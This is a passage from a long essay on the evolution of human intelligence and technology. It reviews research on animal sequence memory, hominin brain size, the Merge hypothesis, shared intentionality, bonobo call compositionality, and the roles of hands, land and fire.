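Neuron counts don't explain why two or three times as many neurons should make such a difference. Cantlon and Piantadosi try to explain this with their theory of information capacity. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon agrees with Darwin that humans and other primates differ only by degree, and adds that "those differences in degree lead to differences in the kind".

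A variation on the ABAB example shows how. Suppose an animal watches strings of two signals, A and B, that follow one of two rules. The first rule repeats AB, giving AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The second puts a run of As before an equally long run of Bs, giving AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on. Both rules allow AB and neither allows a string of three, so they first differ at four signals. An animal that can hold only three signals in mind therefore never has a complete example that would tell the rules apart.

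The animal might still find a shortcut, such as noticing that some strings begin with AA. It would then wrongly accept AAB, because it has not learned the rule. Such shortcuts make real experiments with these patterns hard to interpret.

Cantlon and Piantadosi also tested the idea with a computer model that looks for the shortest program that produces a given sequence. If that program is shorter than the sequence, the sequence has a pattern. Short sequences generally have no shorter program, so even a perfect learner could only memorize them. Patterns began to appear once the learner could hold more than four or five items. The exact number depends on which operations the model starts with, but any learner of this type will have some minimum.

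They also cite a theorem about computers. If a machine's memory grows too slowly as its input gets longer, the machine can recognize only the simplest class of patterns, but slightly faster growth lets it recognize a richer class. The jump is real, but the theorem is a weak guide to brains because it is about memory that grows without limit. Every brain has a fixed amount of memory, so strictly speaking, humans and chimpanzees are both in the simplest class.

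Evidence from children is more direct. At around age five, most children start to pass false-belief tests, which require them to see that someone else is mistaken. Among children aged three to five, the ability to relate several items at once explained 80% of the age-related variation in performance on these tests. This apparently new social insight may therefore depend on general capacity, although the correlation can't prove it.

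### Memory for sequences

If capacity is what matters, humans should also be ahead on tasks that involve very little information. *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) collected 108 experiments on how 14 species of birds and mammals learn the order of two or three signals. Typically, an animal gets food for responding to a red light followed by a green one, but not to green–red, red–red or green–green. On a task like this, pigeons needed 1,000 trials per sequence to reach 85% accuracy, while people who took the same test passed 95% within 25.

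Ghirlanda and his co-authors think that animals do not store the order of signals. In their model, each signal leaves a trace with a strength m between 0 and 1. While the signal is present, m rises at the rate r_up × (1 − m), and afterwards it falls at the rate r_down × m. The animal can use only the traces' current strengths.

Suppose, for illustration, that seeing a signal once raises its trace from 0 to 0.8, seeing it again raises the trace to 0.96, and the trace halves while a different signal is showing. The animal's traces for A and B are then 0.4 and 0.8 after AB, 0 and 0.96 after BB, 0.8 and 0.4 after BA, and 0.96 and 0 after AA. Sequences that leave similar traces are harder to tell apart, so AB should be hard to tell from BB, somewhat easier to tell from BA, and easiest to tell from AA. Experiments found the same order of difficulty. Across 68 sets of data, the model's predictions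 were off by 5.9 percentage points on average.

None of those experiments had been designed to test the idea on great apes. In *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023) showed four bonobos two screens in a row, each blue or yellow, for one second each. The bonobos had to press one button if the two colours came in one particular order (AB) and another button after any other sequence (AA, BA or BB). After an average of about 2,370 trials, their accuracy on the four sequences was still between 46% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%. Five students averaged 79% after about 22 trials.

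One of these bonobos, Kanzi, makes the result harder to interpret. He scored a little above 60% on all four sequences over the whole experiment. He had taken part in language research from a young age, and Cantlon and Piantadosi report that he could distinguish a request to put water in the coke from one to put coke in the water. He had more trouble with requests that named two objects, such as peas and sweet potatoes. That looks more like limited memory than an inability to perceive order, though fading memory traces preserve some information about which word came last.

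Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, suspected that animals fail sequence-memory tests partly because coloured screens mean nothing to them. They dropped a paper towel and a reward into an opaque tube. If the towel went in first, it stopped the reward from falling out of reach, so the order mattered for a physical reason. One chimpanzee learned the task after 324 trials. Children scored 78% on this version but only 52% when the link between order and reward was arbitrary, and they did not catch up on the arbitrary version until age 11.

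Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) point out in their reply, *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, that no chimpanzee passed within the planned 300 trials, that humans were much faster, and that fading memory traces might explain the one success. They are right that a large gap remains. But the children had only 12 test trials, and their trouble with the arbitrary version suggests that part of the adult advantage comes from years of practice with ordered information, such as counting and reading.

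The 108 experiments also raise a problem for the capacity explanation. If performance depended on general capacity, monkeys should learn sequences faster than pigeons and rats. Ghirlanda and colleagues found that all the animal species learned slowly, with no significant difference between them, and that humans learned much faster. This fits a new kind of memory better than more of an old kind. However, the experiments varied so much that they could easily have hidden moderate differences between species.

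### Small brains, large brains and their defenders

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use an equation that predicts a primate's number of cortical neurons from its brain weight. It predicts about 7.8 billion for *Homo floresiensis*, the small hominin from Flores, and 8.2 billion for a chimpanzee. Yet *Homo floresiensis* apparently made tools as sophisticated as those of *Homo erectus*, whose brain was about three times as large. *Evolution of human intelligence* mentions the proposal that *Homo floresiensis* descended from *Homo erectus* and shrank on its island.

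A defender of the capacity explanation can reply that the species may have inherited a reorganized brain or toolmaking traditions from larger-brained ancestors. Its neurons may also have been packed unusually densely, which we can't check because fossil skulls preserve no neurons. The simplest reply is that the species never got beyond stone tools, as we would expect if the threshold were above its level. But each of these replies has a drawback. If a chimpanzee-sized brain was enough for such tools, stone toolmaking is not evidence that a hominin had more capacity than an ape.

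*Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa roughly 335,000 to 236,000 years ago and had a brain of about 465 to 610 cubic centimetres. The same equation gives it 8 to 11 billion cortical neurons, about the same as a gorilla. Its discoverers argue that it buried its dead and engraved cave walls. Other archaeologists dispute both claims, and excavators have found no stone tools they can firmly link to the species, so for now *Homo naledi* is weak evidence against the capacity explanation. If the burials are confirmed, symbolic behaviour requires a much smaller brain than most versions of that explanation assume.

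Neanderthals pose the opposite problem, because their brains were as large as ours or slightly larger, yet they developed no industry. Their brain volume may overstate how many cortical neurons they had, but the better reply is that *Homo sapiens* had no industry either when Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago. Humans with fully modern brains went without farming for more than 90% of their history. Neanderthals may therefore have had enough capacity, but a large brain was not enough by itself to produce industry quickly. This is consistent with Cantlon and Piantadosi's view that capacity grew as an adaptation to an increasingly demanding culture.

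Defenders of the theory can answer the elephant and whale examples by pointing to neuron counts. This works well for the elephant and probably for the minke whale, but it fails if pilot whales really have 37 billion neurons. Defenders would then have to argue that whale neurons do less. Some evidence supports this. Minke whale neurons have fewer branches and connection points than those of the giraffe, which has a much smaller brain, and they may use much of their energy to produce heat. But if capacity can mean neurons, density or connections depending on the animal, the theory becomes hard to refute. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is difficult to measure directly.

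### A threshold or only a gradient?

On most simple tasks, species differ greatly, but by degree. One task is to pick the odd one out of three objects. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that monkeys reached 90% accuracy after 3,508 trials and chimpanzees after 2,208. Children aged three to five took 203 trials and six-year-olds took 96, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Memory for recent items fades about three times as fast in pigeons as in monkeys, and three times as fast in monkeys as in humans.

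Single tasks can still have sharp thresholds, as the strings of As and Bs show. But if one task needs three items and others need five or seven, overall ability will rise in many small steps. A general threshold would require many important tasks to become possible at about the same capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi come close to claiming this when they argue that analogies, nested phrases and the rule behind counting all need at least four items.

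However, apes do not seem to be limited to holding fewer than four items in mind. Trained chimpanzees can recall the positions of five numerals about as well as people, and baboons can manage spatial sequences of four. Chimpanzees usually fail analogies involving four items, but succeed once they have learned tokens for "same" and "different". So the number of items can't be the whole obstacle, and how much an animal has learned to represent with each item also matters.

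The evidence therefore supports a gradient in capacity, with abrupt gains on particular tasks. It does not show one level at which technology became possible, though such a level could still exist. Apart from the whales whose neuron counts are disputed, no living species is known to fall between the great apes' 9 billion cortical neurons and the human average of about 16 billion. The hominins that probably did are extinct, so their abilities cannot be tested.

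## Did humans gain one new mental ability?

A larger brain explains gradual differences between species better than it explains why animals of every size are so slow to learn the order of two signals. Perhaps humans gained a mental ability that other animals lack. Linguists have proposed that this ability is an operation in grammar. Psychologists have proposed that it is a way of reasoning about relations, or a set of skills for sharing goals and attention with other people.

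### Merge

In 2002 Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch suggested that recursion is the only part of the human language faculty that no other animal has. Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick later traced it to a single operation, *Merge*, which joins two expressions into a new one. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (2014), by Bolhuis, Tattersall, Chomsky and Berwick, gives the example of joining "the" and "apples" to form {the, apples}. Merge can also apply to its own output. Joining "ate" to {the, apples} gives {ate, {the, apples}}, and a speaker can repeat the step without limit.

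The same operation explains why some words seem to be in the wrong place. In "Guess what boys eat", "what" comes before the verb but stands for the thing eaten, which normally comes after the verb. On this account, Merge first builds {boys, {eat, what}}. It then joins "what", which is already inside that set, to the whole set, giving {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}. Speakers pronounce only the first copy of "what".

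The best argument for Merge as a theory of grammar is that one simple operation produces both nested phrases and displaced words. Bolhuis and colleagues report that chimpanzees who learned signs from people never combined them hierarchically, and that nobody has found hierarchical structure in the natural communication of any other species.

### The argument for a single mutation

In their 2016 book *Why Only Us*, Berwick and Chomsky argued that Merge came from one mutation. They reasoned that a mind either has Merge or lacks it, because two words cannot be half-joined. The rest of their argument depends on when Merge appeared. Bolhuis and colleagues treat symbolic objects as the best available sign of language, and the earliest they accept are pierced shell beads about 100,000 years old and engraved plaques about 80,000 years old from Blombos Cave in South Africa. Children from every living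 population learn any language equally well, so Merge presumably existed before people spread out of Africa. Berwick and Chomsky concluded that it appeared within roughly 100,000 years, too short a time for several mutations to arise and spread.

In *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* (2020), de Boer, Thompson and colleagues accepted these assumptions and tested the conclusion. They calculated how likely a mutation with a given benefit is to occur, and how likely it is to then spread to everyone. They measured the benefit by the *selection coefficient*, s. People with the mutation have, on average, 1 + s times as many children as people without it.

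Even helpful mutations usually disappear, because the first few carriers may happen to leave no descendants. In a population of thousands, the chance that a single new copy eventually spreads to everyone is approximately

1 − e^(−2s / (2 + s))

A mutation that doubles the number of children (s = 1) therefore spreads 49% of the time, and one that raises the number by 10% spreads 9% of the time. This favours the large mutation, and de Boer and colleagues agree that it could have spread in the time available.

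However, such mutations hardly ever occur. Evolutionary theory suggests that large benefits are exponentially rarer than small ones, and experiments broadly agree. De Boer and colleagues assumed that the average beneficial mutation increases its carrier's number of children by one-thirtieth. The share of beneficial mutations that increase it by at least a fraction s is then e^(−30s). About 1 in 20 adds 10% or more, but only about 1 in 10 trillion at least doubles the number. A mutation that doubles the number of children is five times as likely to spread as one that adds 10%, but about 500 billion times rarer.

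Small mutations also have the advantage that several can spread at the same time, and if one dies out, another with a similar effect will probably occur later. De Boer and colleagues simulated a series of improvements that together doubled the number of children, and found it "exceedingly unlikely" that one step would be enough. A rough calculation from their formulas gives about 15 steps. Some of the steps were usually fairly large, with benefits of 10% to 40%.

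The figure of one-thirtieth comes from a small set of experiments on viruses, so it may be wrong for humans. But even if beneficial mutations increased the number of children by 20% on average, only about 1 in 150 such mutations would double it.

A more important limitation is that the model measures a mutation by its effect on the number of children, which may not match how new the resulting mental ability is. A mutation that created Merge but at first gave its carriers only 10% more children would be quite plausible by these formulas. De Boer and colleagues therefore refute the claim that evolution *requires* a single mutation and show that a single mutation with an enormous benefit is very improbable, but they do not show that Merge evolved gradually.

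The model also depends on how Merge first benefited people. Berwick and Chomsky hold that it initially helped them think and that communication was a secondary use. If Merge had been useful only for conversation, the first person to have it would have had nobody to use it with. De Boer and colleagues found that a mutation is far less likely to spread if its benefit depends on how many other people have it.

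In *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, Martins and Boeckx (2019) object to an earlier step in the argument, which infers a single genetic change from an indivisible operation. An operation that works only when complete can still have evolved in several steps. They suggest that joining two separate expressions, as in {the, book}, evolved before rejoining part of an expression to the whole, as when "what" moves to the front of a question.

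Berwick and Chomsky (2019) replied in *All or nothing* that each of these is Merge with an extra condition, so neither can be a simpler forerunner of it. They are right about the definitions, but *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* (2019) argues that these definitions combine several separable properties under one word. One is joining words in pairs, and another is repeating the operation on its own results. If human ancestors could once join two words but not nest the result, they had something that could reasonably count as half of Merge.

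Berwick and Chomsky also accept that many evolutionary steps came before Merge, and that a formally simple operation can have a complex evolutionary history. Merge could therefore have been the last of many changes that language required, and only part of the reason humans alone have language.

### Relations between relations

*Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) argues that the difference between humans and other animals is much more fundamental than grammar. Many animals can perceive relations, such as whether two shapes look the same, but according to Penn and colleagues, only humans can reason about *relations between relations*. A preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. Birds do not look like dogs and nests do not look like doghouses, so the child has to compare how the members of each pair are related. Penn and colleagues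 believe that this ability also underlies grammar, logic, explaining events by unseen forces and understanding other minds. If they are right, one change could account for much more of human achievement than Merge could.

Several animals seem to be counterexamples. In a standard test, the animal sees a pair of identical objects (AA) and must choose another identical pair (BB) over a mixed one (CD). After a mixed pair (EF), it must choose a mixed pair (GH) over an identical one (JJ). The task looks like matching one relation to another. Chimpanzees with some experience of tokens as symbols have passed, and so have three orangutans and a gorilla with no symbol training.

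Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass by judging how varied each display looks. It needs only the rule "if the first display had little variety, choose the one with little variety", which it can follow without representing "same" or "different" as a relation. An experiment with two baboons and two people supports this reply. Both species learned to match displays of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. When the experimenters cut the first display to two icons, the people's performance hardly changed. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were the same, but could only guess when they were different.

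A standard measure of variety, called *entropy*, predicts this lopsided result. Identical icons have an entropy of 0 however many there are. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4, but two different icons have an entropy of only 1, which is harder to tell from 0. Pigeons, too, judge sameness more easily in displays of 16 items than of two.

This is good evidence about how those animals solved the task, but it does not show that they could never learn another way. In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, Wasserman (2008) points out that nobody knows which early experiences lead to relational thought in children. Animals might get further if they had the same experiences. In *Taking symbols for granted?*, Lupyan (2008) accepts much of what Penn and colleagues say about animals' limits but asks whether the difference comes from external symbols such as words.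 The chimpanzees that solved analogies only after learning tokens for "same" and "different" fit this suggestion well. A child who has words for these relations can treat each one as a single thing and compare it with another. Cantlon and Piantadosi's proposed four-item requirement is another possible explanation.

The dispute is partly about what a person would be like without culture. Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy have predicted that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would have cognitive skills not very different from an ape's. Penn and colleagues believe that language and culture can't fully explain the difference between human and ape minds, so on their view the child should still reason in ways that apes cannot. The experiment would be unethical, so the nearest substitute is to compare apes with very young children, although even toddlers have already learned a great deal from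 other people.

### Shared goals and attention

The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that humans are unusually good at thinking together, not especially clever as individuals. He calls the ability behind this *shared intentionality*. When two people carry a log, each has the goal of moving it *together*, and each knows the other has this goal too. Similarly, in joint attention, a parent and a baby look at a dog and each knows the other is looking too. Tomasello and Moll argue that this ability lets people combine their brainpower to create practices, tools and institutions.

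O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022), in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, describe how shared intentionality could have led to technology. Chimpanzees often invent things, but they learn from others mainly when they have no solution of their own. In one experiment, chimpanzees that had solved a problem watched three others solve it differently. The observers kept to their own method even when the new one would have earned a larger reward, whereas children switched. If everyone adopts the first method that works and stops looking, a better method can't spread. O'Madagain and Tomasello think humans overcame this limit when they began to depend on hunting together, which gave experts a reason to teach their partners. They place this change before *Homo sapiens* and see clear evidence of collaborative foraging by about 400,000 years ago.

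*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reports the best-known test of these ideas, in which 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half did the same 16 tasks. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as it moved, comparing quantities and choosing a suitable tool. The social tasks included copying a solution, understanding pointing and working out what someone was trying to do. The children should have done better on both kinds of task if humans simply have greater general intelligence, but only on the social tasks if the human advantage is mainly social.

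| Average correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

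The averages fit Tomasello's prediction almost perfectly, but some individual tasks fit it less well. The children and chimpanzees scored about the same on causes and tools only because of one task, a single trial in which they had to use a stick to pull in a reward. 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded, but only 23% of the children did. On the other three tasks in that group, which required a judgement before acting, the children averaged 80% and the chimpanzees 63%. Excluding learning from a demonstration shrinks the children's lead on social tasks from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still large.

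Herrmann and colleagues noticed the first of these problems and acknowledge that what distinguishes humans may be a general ability to understand hidden causes, with other people's thoughts as a special case. This is close to what Penn and colleagues propose. The children had also been using language for about a year, so their social advantage may partly result from language.

Other studies using the same tasks raise doubts about how much the tests can detect. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* found no general advantage for apes over monkeys, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) found that ravens performed about as well as great apes. These animals may be equally intelligent, which would count against the idea that capacity grows with brain size. Or the tasks may be too easy or too crude to reveal differences,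 in which case a tie between children and chimpanzees on the physical tasks would mean little.

The testing conditions differed too. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* criticizes studies that compare caged apes with uncaged children, because the cage could account for any difference in their scores. *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions* (2019) describes an earlier study in which dogs behind a barrier were significantly worse at following human cues than dogs without one, but children found the hidden objects equally well with or without a barrier. In Herrmann and colleagues' study, some of the apes sat behind the same type of transparent window as the children. The apes were also bolder than the children with new people and objects, so shyness is unlikely to explain the result, although the children had a parent in the room.

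Even if the social difference is real, it could come from something simpler than a new mental ability. Moore (2025) discusses one such hypothesis in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*. Human babies' minds develop quickly but their bodies develop slowly, so they spend months watching their caregivers at an age when a young chimpanzee can already explore alone. This could give humans a lasting habit of learning from other people.

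*Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* (2023) adds that the benefits of cooperation cannot explain why it evolved in humans and not in chimpanzees, because evolution does not select traits for their future benefits. O'Madagain and Tomasello explain the difference by proposing that our ancestors came to depend on prey that no individual could catch alone. But on their account, the mental ability depends on a particular way of life.

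Herrmann and colleagues mention studies in which dogs did better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones. Being good at reading human signals is therefore not enough to produce technology, though dogs don't have all the skills that Tomasello describes.

### Is language one ability?

All three proposals treat language as either the crucial ability or a product of it. But speaking a language involves learning to produce new sounds, referring to absent things, combining words into larger meanings and nesting those combinations inside one another. If these abilities evolved separately, humans did not gain language as a single ability.

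Vocal learning clearly evolved separately. Songbirds and parrots learn sounds by imitation, much as human infants do, and Bolhuis and colleagues note similarities in the brain organization behind it. They report that great apes lack this ability, although apes are far more closely related to humans. But birdsong shows no sign of the hierarchical structure of a sentence, and deaf people who use sign languages have full grammar without speech. Learning sounds and building sentences are therefore different abilities.

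Whether apes combine meanings is harder to establish. Linguists call a combination *compositional* if its meaning comes from the meanings of its parts. The simpler type adds the meanings together, as in "French surgeon", which describes someone who is both French and a surgeon. In the other type, one part changes the meaning of the other, as in "former surgeon", which describes someone who is no longer a surgeon. Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, reported that wild bonobos use both types. They found four compositional combinations, three of the second type, and every call in the bonobos' repertoire appeared in at least one.

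Researchers inferred the meanings of bonobo calls from context. For each call, Berthet recorded hundreds of details, including whether the caller was feeding, whether another group was near and how others reacted, according to Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language*. A statistical method then placed calls with similar contexts close together on a map. On this interpretation, one call means roughly "pay attention to me" and another "I am excited", but together they mean the caller is in distress. The University of Zurich's announcement, *Bonobos combine calls*, suggests that human ancestors were combining calls in this way at least seven million years ago.

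Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026), in *Structure without semantics*, have since found a serious flaw in the statistics. They replaced each contextual detail with a simulated coin toss and repeated the analysis 10,000 times. About 5% of runs should have produced a significant result by chance, but 34.5% did, and 84.3% did when they kept the gaps in the original data. They then analysed the real data with a more suitable test, which randomly reassigned the names of the calls. About 26% of these random arrangements separated the calls at least as well as the real names did.

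The bonobo study is therefore no longer good evidence for compositionality, but it isn't evidence against it either. The new test found no clear sign that calls of any type, single or combined, even have distinct contexts. Bonobos surely use some calls in different situations, so the data are probably too limited to settle the matter, since each combination appeared only 5 to 18 times.

Experiments that play recorded calls to animals are more convincing. The New York Times (2025) describes one in which chimpanzees heard two calls that may form a snake alarm. They only glanced towards the sound when they heard either call alone, but some leaped into a tree when they heard the pair. Even so, a pair of calls may not be a single message. *Compositionality in human and animal communication* (2025) discusses Japanese great tits, which gather to mob a predator when they hear an alert call followed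 by a recruitment call. The birds could be hearing "danger" and "come here" separately and inferring that there is a predator to mob. The behaviour of southern pied babblers is harder to explain this way. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* (2025) reports that they often ignore alert calls, yet approach faster after an alert and a recruitment call together than after a recruitment call alone.

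*Utterance evolution* (2026), a review of this research, divides the path to human-style communication into several transitions and concludes that great apes have made most of them. This may be too generous, since some of the evidence is of the same type as the bonobo study. But dividing language into parts makes sense, because other species have some of the parts and none is known to have them all. Songbirds learn sounds, honeybees dance to show where distant food is, and Kanzi the bonobo could use word order, though he seems to have struggled with nested phrases.

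Defenders of Merge can reply that most of these parts belong to communication, and that language proper is a system for thought. But by Bolhuis and colleagues' own account, language needed at least three things working together: Merge, a way to express thoughts outwardly, and the basic concepts that words stand for.

### A threshold that several things must cross together

*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) proposes that language is a threshold for this reason, and compares it with the genetic code. Genes contain the instructions for building proteins and for building the molecular machinery that reads those instructions. The code and the machinery are each useless without the other.

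They express the problem with two equations. A code C produces an interpreter I, so I = f(C). The interpreter in turn helps preserve and reproduce the code, so C = g(I). A lasting system needs a code and an interpreter that satisfy both equations, as well as feedback that corrects errors and keeps the two matched. In language, the code is a set of words and rules, and the interpreters are the people who understand them. People become interpreters by learning the language, and the language survives only if enough people keep using it.

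The feedback comes from cooperation, which Prokopenko and colleagues describe with a model called the *Stag Hunt*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person hunting hares alone gets 2 units of food. Two people who hunt a stag together get 3 units each, but someone who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. If a fraction p of the group hunts stags, a stag hunter can expect 3p units, which is more than 2 only when p is above two-thirds. Cooperation spreads to everyone if p is above that level, but people give up on stags if it is below.

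If shared signals make joint hunts more successful and raise each hunter's share to 5 units, the critical level falls to 40%. Cooperation will then spread if half the group hunts stags, whereas without the signals it would have collapsed. If cooperation collapses, people lose much of their reason to maintain the signals, so language and cooperation can either establish each other or fail together.

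Prokopenko and colleagues suggest that the combined system often has a *saddle point*. A ball placed at the front or back of a saddle rolls towards the middle, but a slight push to the side makes it roll off. Similarly, a species could move towards language for a long time, acquiring more complex calls, and then settle into a stable way of communicating that never becomes language. This would explain why animals can have several language-like abilities without developing language.

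So far this is a conjecture. Prokopenko and colleagues do not fit their model to data from any species or estimate how often a lineage would get through. They do offer a testable prediction that human languages should be close to the best possible balance between the speaker's effort and the listener's, while animal communication should not. But human languages could also have reached that balance through long use and gradual improvement after language began.

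They deny that the threshold is "a conjunction of species-specific adaptations", because the same two functions, lasting shared symbols and the ability to nest them, would matter equally in dolphins or extraterrestrials. That is a reasonable point about which species could have language, but a threshold that requires a code, interpreters and stabilizing feedback at the same time is itself a conjunction. Unlike the five independent traits in the earlier example, these parts are of little use without one another, so any gains would come quickly once all three were present.

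This passage was less narrow if even a very small language would have been useful. Prokopenko and colleagues cite a scenario from the biologist Eörs Szathmáry in which early *Homo erectus* faced a shortage of fruit but could scavenge the carcasses of large animals. Someone who found a carcass had to tell the others about it and recruit enough of them to secure the meat. A few signals for things out of sight would have helped immediately, so the code and its interpreters could have developed together a few words at a time. On this account, language began partly because hominins lived on land among large animals and had run short of fruit, and not only because of anything new in their minds.

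## Why might a clever animal also need hands, land and fire?

An animal's body and surroundings limit what it can do with its intelligence. E. O. Wilson argued in *The Social Conquest of Earth* (2012) that only humans had developed technology because of the "extreme improbability" of the *preadaptations* it requires. Preadaptations are traits that evolve for one purpose and later make something else possible. Grasping hands, for example, first evolved for life in the trees.

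### Wilson's and Pinker's lists

Wilson's list of steps starts with living on land, which the use of fire requires, followed by having a large body. In the book extracts reproduced in Friedemann's *Where do we come from, who are we*, Wilson argues that an animal weighing less than a kilogram has too small a brain for advanced reasoning. An insect also could not carry a flame without burning. Leafcutter ants have farmed for 20 million years without making any significant advance. The remaining steps are hands with soft fingertips, upright walking to free the hands, a diet with substantial meat, control of fire, and campsites that people guarded and returned to.

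Wilson compares these campsites to nests. In *A Portrait of E.T.* (2014), he counts only 20 known cases in which animals evolved an altruistic division of labour at a protected nest. Fourteen were insects, three were shrimps and three were mammals (two African mole rats and humans). Of these, only humans had bodies large enough for a human-sized brain. However, Smithsonian Magazine's *Edward O. Wilson's New Take on Human Nature* notes that some biologists would not class humans with ants, because only one or a few members of an ant colony reproduce. If they are right, we can learn less about humans from the history of nests.

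Pinker (2010), in *The Cognitive Niche*, focuses more on why greater intelligence benefited hominins in particular. Almost everything an animal eats, apart from fruit, is part of another organism that has evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison. An animal that understands cause and effect can invent a trap within its own lifetime, while its prey can respond only by evolving over many generations.

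Pinker gives the example of the Yanomamö of the Amazon, who hunt armadillos that live in long burrows with several entrances. The hunters burn material from old termite nests at one entrance, fan the smoke inside, and seal the other entrances where smoke comes out. Then they put their ears to the ground and dig where they hear movement. Once, when they had dug several holes and found nothing, a hunter tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it so that the others could locate the noise.

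This took knowledge and reasoning, but also hands, fire and companions. Any ecosystem offers such opportunities, so Pinker asks why hominins in particular took them. A large brain uses a lot of energy, makes birth harder and adds to the risk of injury. Pinker suggests that hominins benefited more from a large brain, despite these drawbacks, because they already had free, grasping hands, ate some meat and lived in groups.

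Wilson's argument is mainly about what a clever animal can build, while Pinker's is about whether an animal will become clever. A dolphin can't smelt copper, and if Pinker is right, it is also less likely to evolve a human mind, because without hands it would gain less from one.

### What hands add

To make a stone-tipped spear, an animal has to hold a shaft steady, shape it and attach a point. Grasping limbs make this possible, and sensitive fingertips let the maker feel what is going wrong. An animal that walks upright can also carry the finished spear, or the stone for the next one. Pinker argues that once an animal has such hands, even a small improvement in its ability to imagine changing its surroundings can lead to a better tool, so the improvement is more likely to spread.

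The fossil record fits this order of events. According to Pinker, grasping hands and upright walking came before the hominin brain grew and tools developed, so neither can be a product of human intelligence. It is less clear whether hands promote intelligence in animals generally. Pinker knew of no review that had looked for a correlation between the two, though he found the intelligence of octopuses suggestive.

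Plenty of species have the dexterity to use tools but don't use them, so hands alone are not enough. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, a review of how tool use begins, lists animals that learned to use tools in laboratories, including Japanese macaques, marmosets, two species of crow and small rodents called degus. Some needed thousands of trials, and none is known to use tools habitually in the wild. One explanation is that teeth, claws and beaks usually work just as well. Another is that many animals have little urge to combine objects.

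Wilson found it "hard to imagine any civilization built with beaks, talons, and scrapers". Crows and cockatoos make tools, so he set the minimum for toolmaking too high, but his doubt is more reasonable for complex technology. A bird can pin a twig under one foot and trim it with its beak, but binding a stone point to a shaft would be much harder.

### What land adds

*Tool use as adaptation* reports that tool use seems to be even rarer under water than on land. *Evidence of tool use in a seabird* suggests this is because the sea offers few loose objects to use as tools and little hidden food to reach with them. The lack of fire can't be the reason, since no animal tools require it.

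Tools also tend to drift away in water. *The fourth dimension of tool use* points out that when a capuchin monkey finishes cracking nuts, its stones and anvil usually stay where they are, so a young monkey can practise with them. In Shark Bay, Western Australia, some dolphins wear sponges on their snouts to search the sea floor for fish. Strong currents sweep the used sponges away, and only a small part of the population learns the technique.

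Some wild dolphins use sponges to search the sea floor for prey. Patterson and Mann (2011), in *The Ecological Conditions That Favor Tool Use and Innovation*, called this the only known case of tool use by wild whales or dolphins. To identify the prey, Patterson and Mann searched the sea floor with sponges themselves. They found fish that burrow under rubble and have no swim bladder, the gas-filled organ that makes many fish easy to detect by echolocation. Dolphins elsewhere find buried fish by echolocation alone, so most of them have little need for a tool.

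Seafood can encourage land animals to use tools. *Coupling of coastal activity with tidal cycles is stronger in tool-using capuchins* reports that among capuchins foraging in mangroves, apparently only tool users can eat snails. Some macaques open oysters with stones.

Life on land may also favour planning. *A Bayesian Analysis of Technological Intelligence in Land and Oceans* (2023) discusses the theory that because animals can see much farther through air than through water, land gives predators more opportunity to use complicated strategies and prey more opportunity to develop complicated responses. Octopuses are a better counterexample than dolphins, because they are good at complex learning and their ancestors never left the sea. Dolphins' ancestors lived on land and could have passed on some ability to plan.

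### What fire adds

Fire makes some foods safer and more nourishing, keeps predators away, gives people a place to gather and lets them live in cold regions. Its main use in later technology is to change materials. Baking clay at several hundred degrees hardens it permanently. Copper melts at 1,085°C, and burning charcoal supplies both the heat for smelting and the gas that removes oxygen from the ore.

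The astrophysicist Adam Frank applies the same reasoning as Wilson to other planets. He told the University of Rochester that intelligent creatures might evolve on a world without oxygen, but that without fire they would never develop higher technology, which "requires fuel and melting".

Other energy sources might be able to replace fire. Wilson's later chapter allows for any powerful energy source that is easy to carry. In Big Think, Frank calls burning in open air the "simplest and easiest way" to reach high temperatures, but raises the possibility of using volcanic heat. *A Bayesian Analysis of Technological Intelligence in Land and Oceans* considers some other energy sources plausible substitutes.

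On Earth, underwater heat sources look like poor substitutes for fire. Hot springs on the ocean floor reach about 400°C, enough to melt lead but not copper. Fresh lava is hot enough to melt copper, but its surface hardens almost immediately in seawater, and an animal couldn't carry it to a workshop. Fire on land is also much easier to begin using. Wilson notes that early hominins would have found animals that wildfires had killed and cooked, so they could learn what fire was good for before they could make it.

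### Could a human brain run on raw food?

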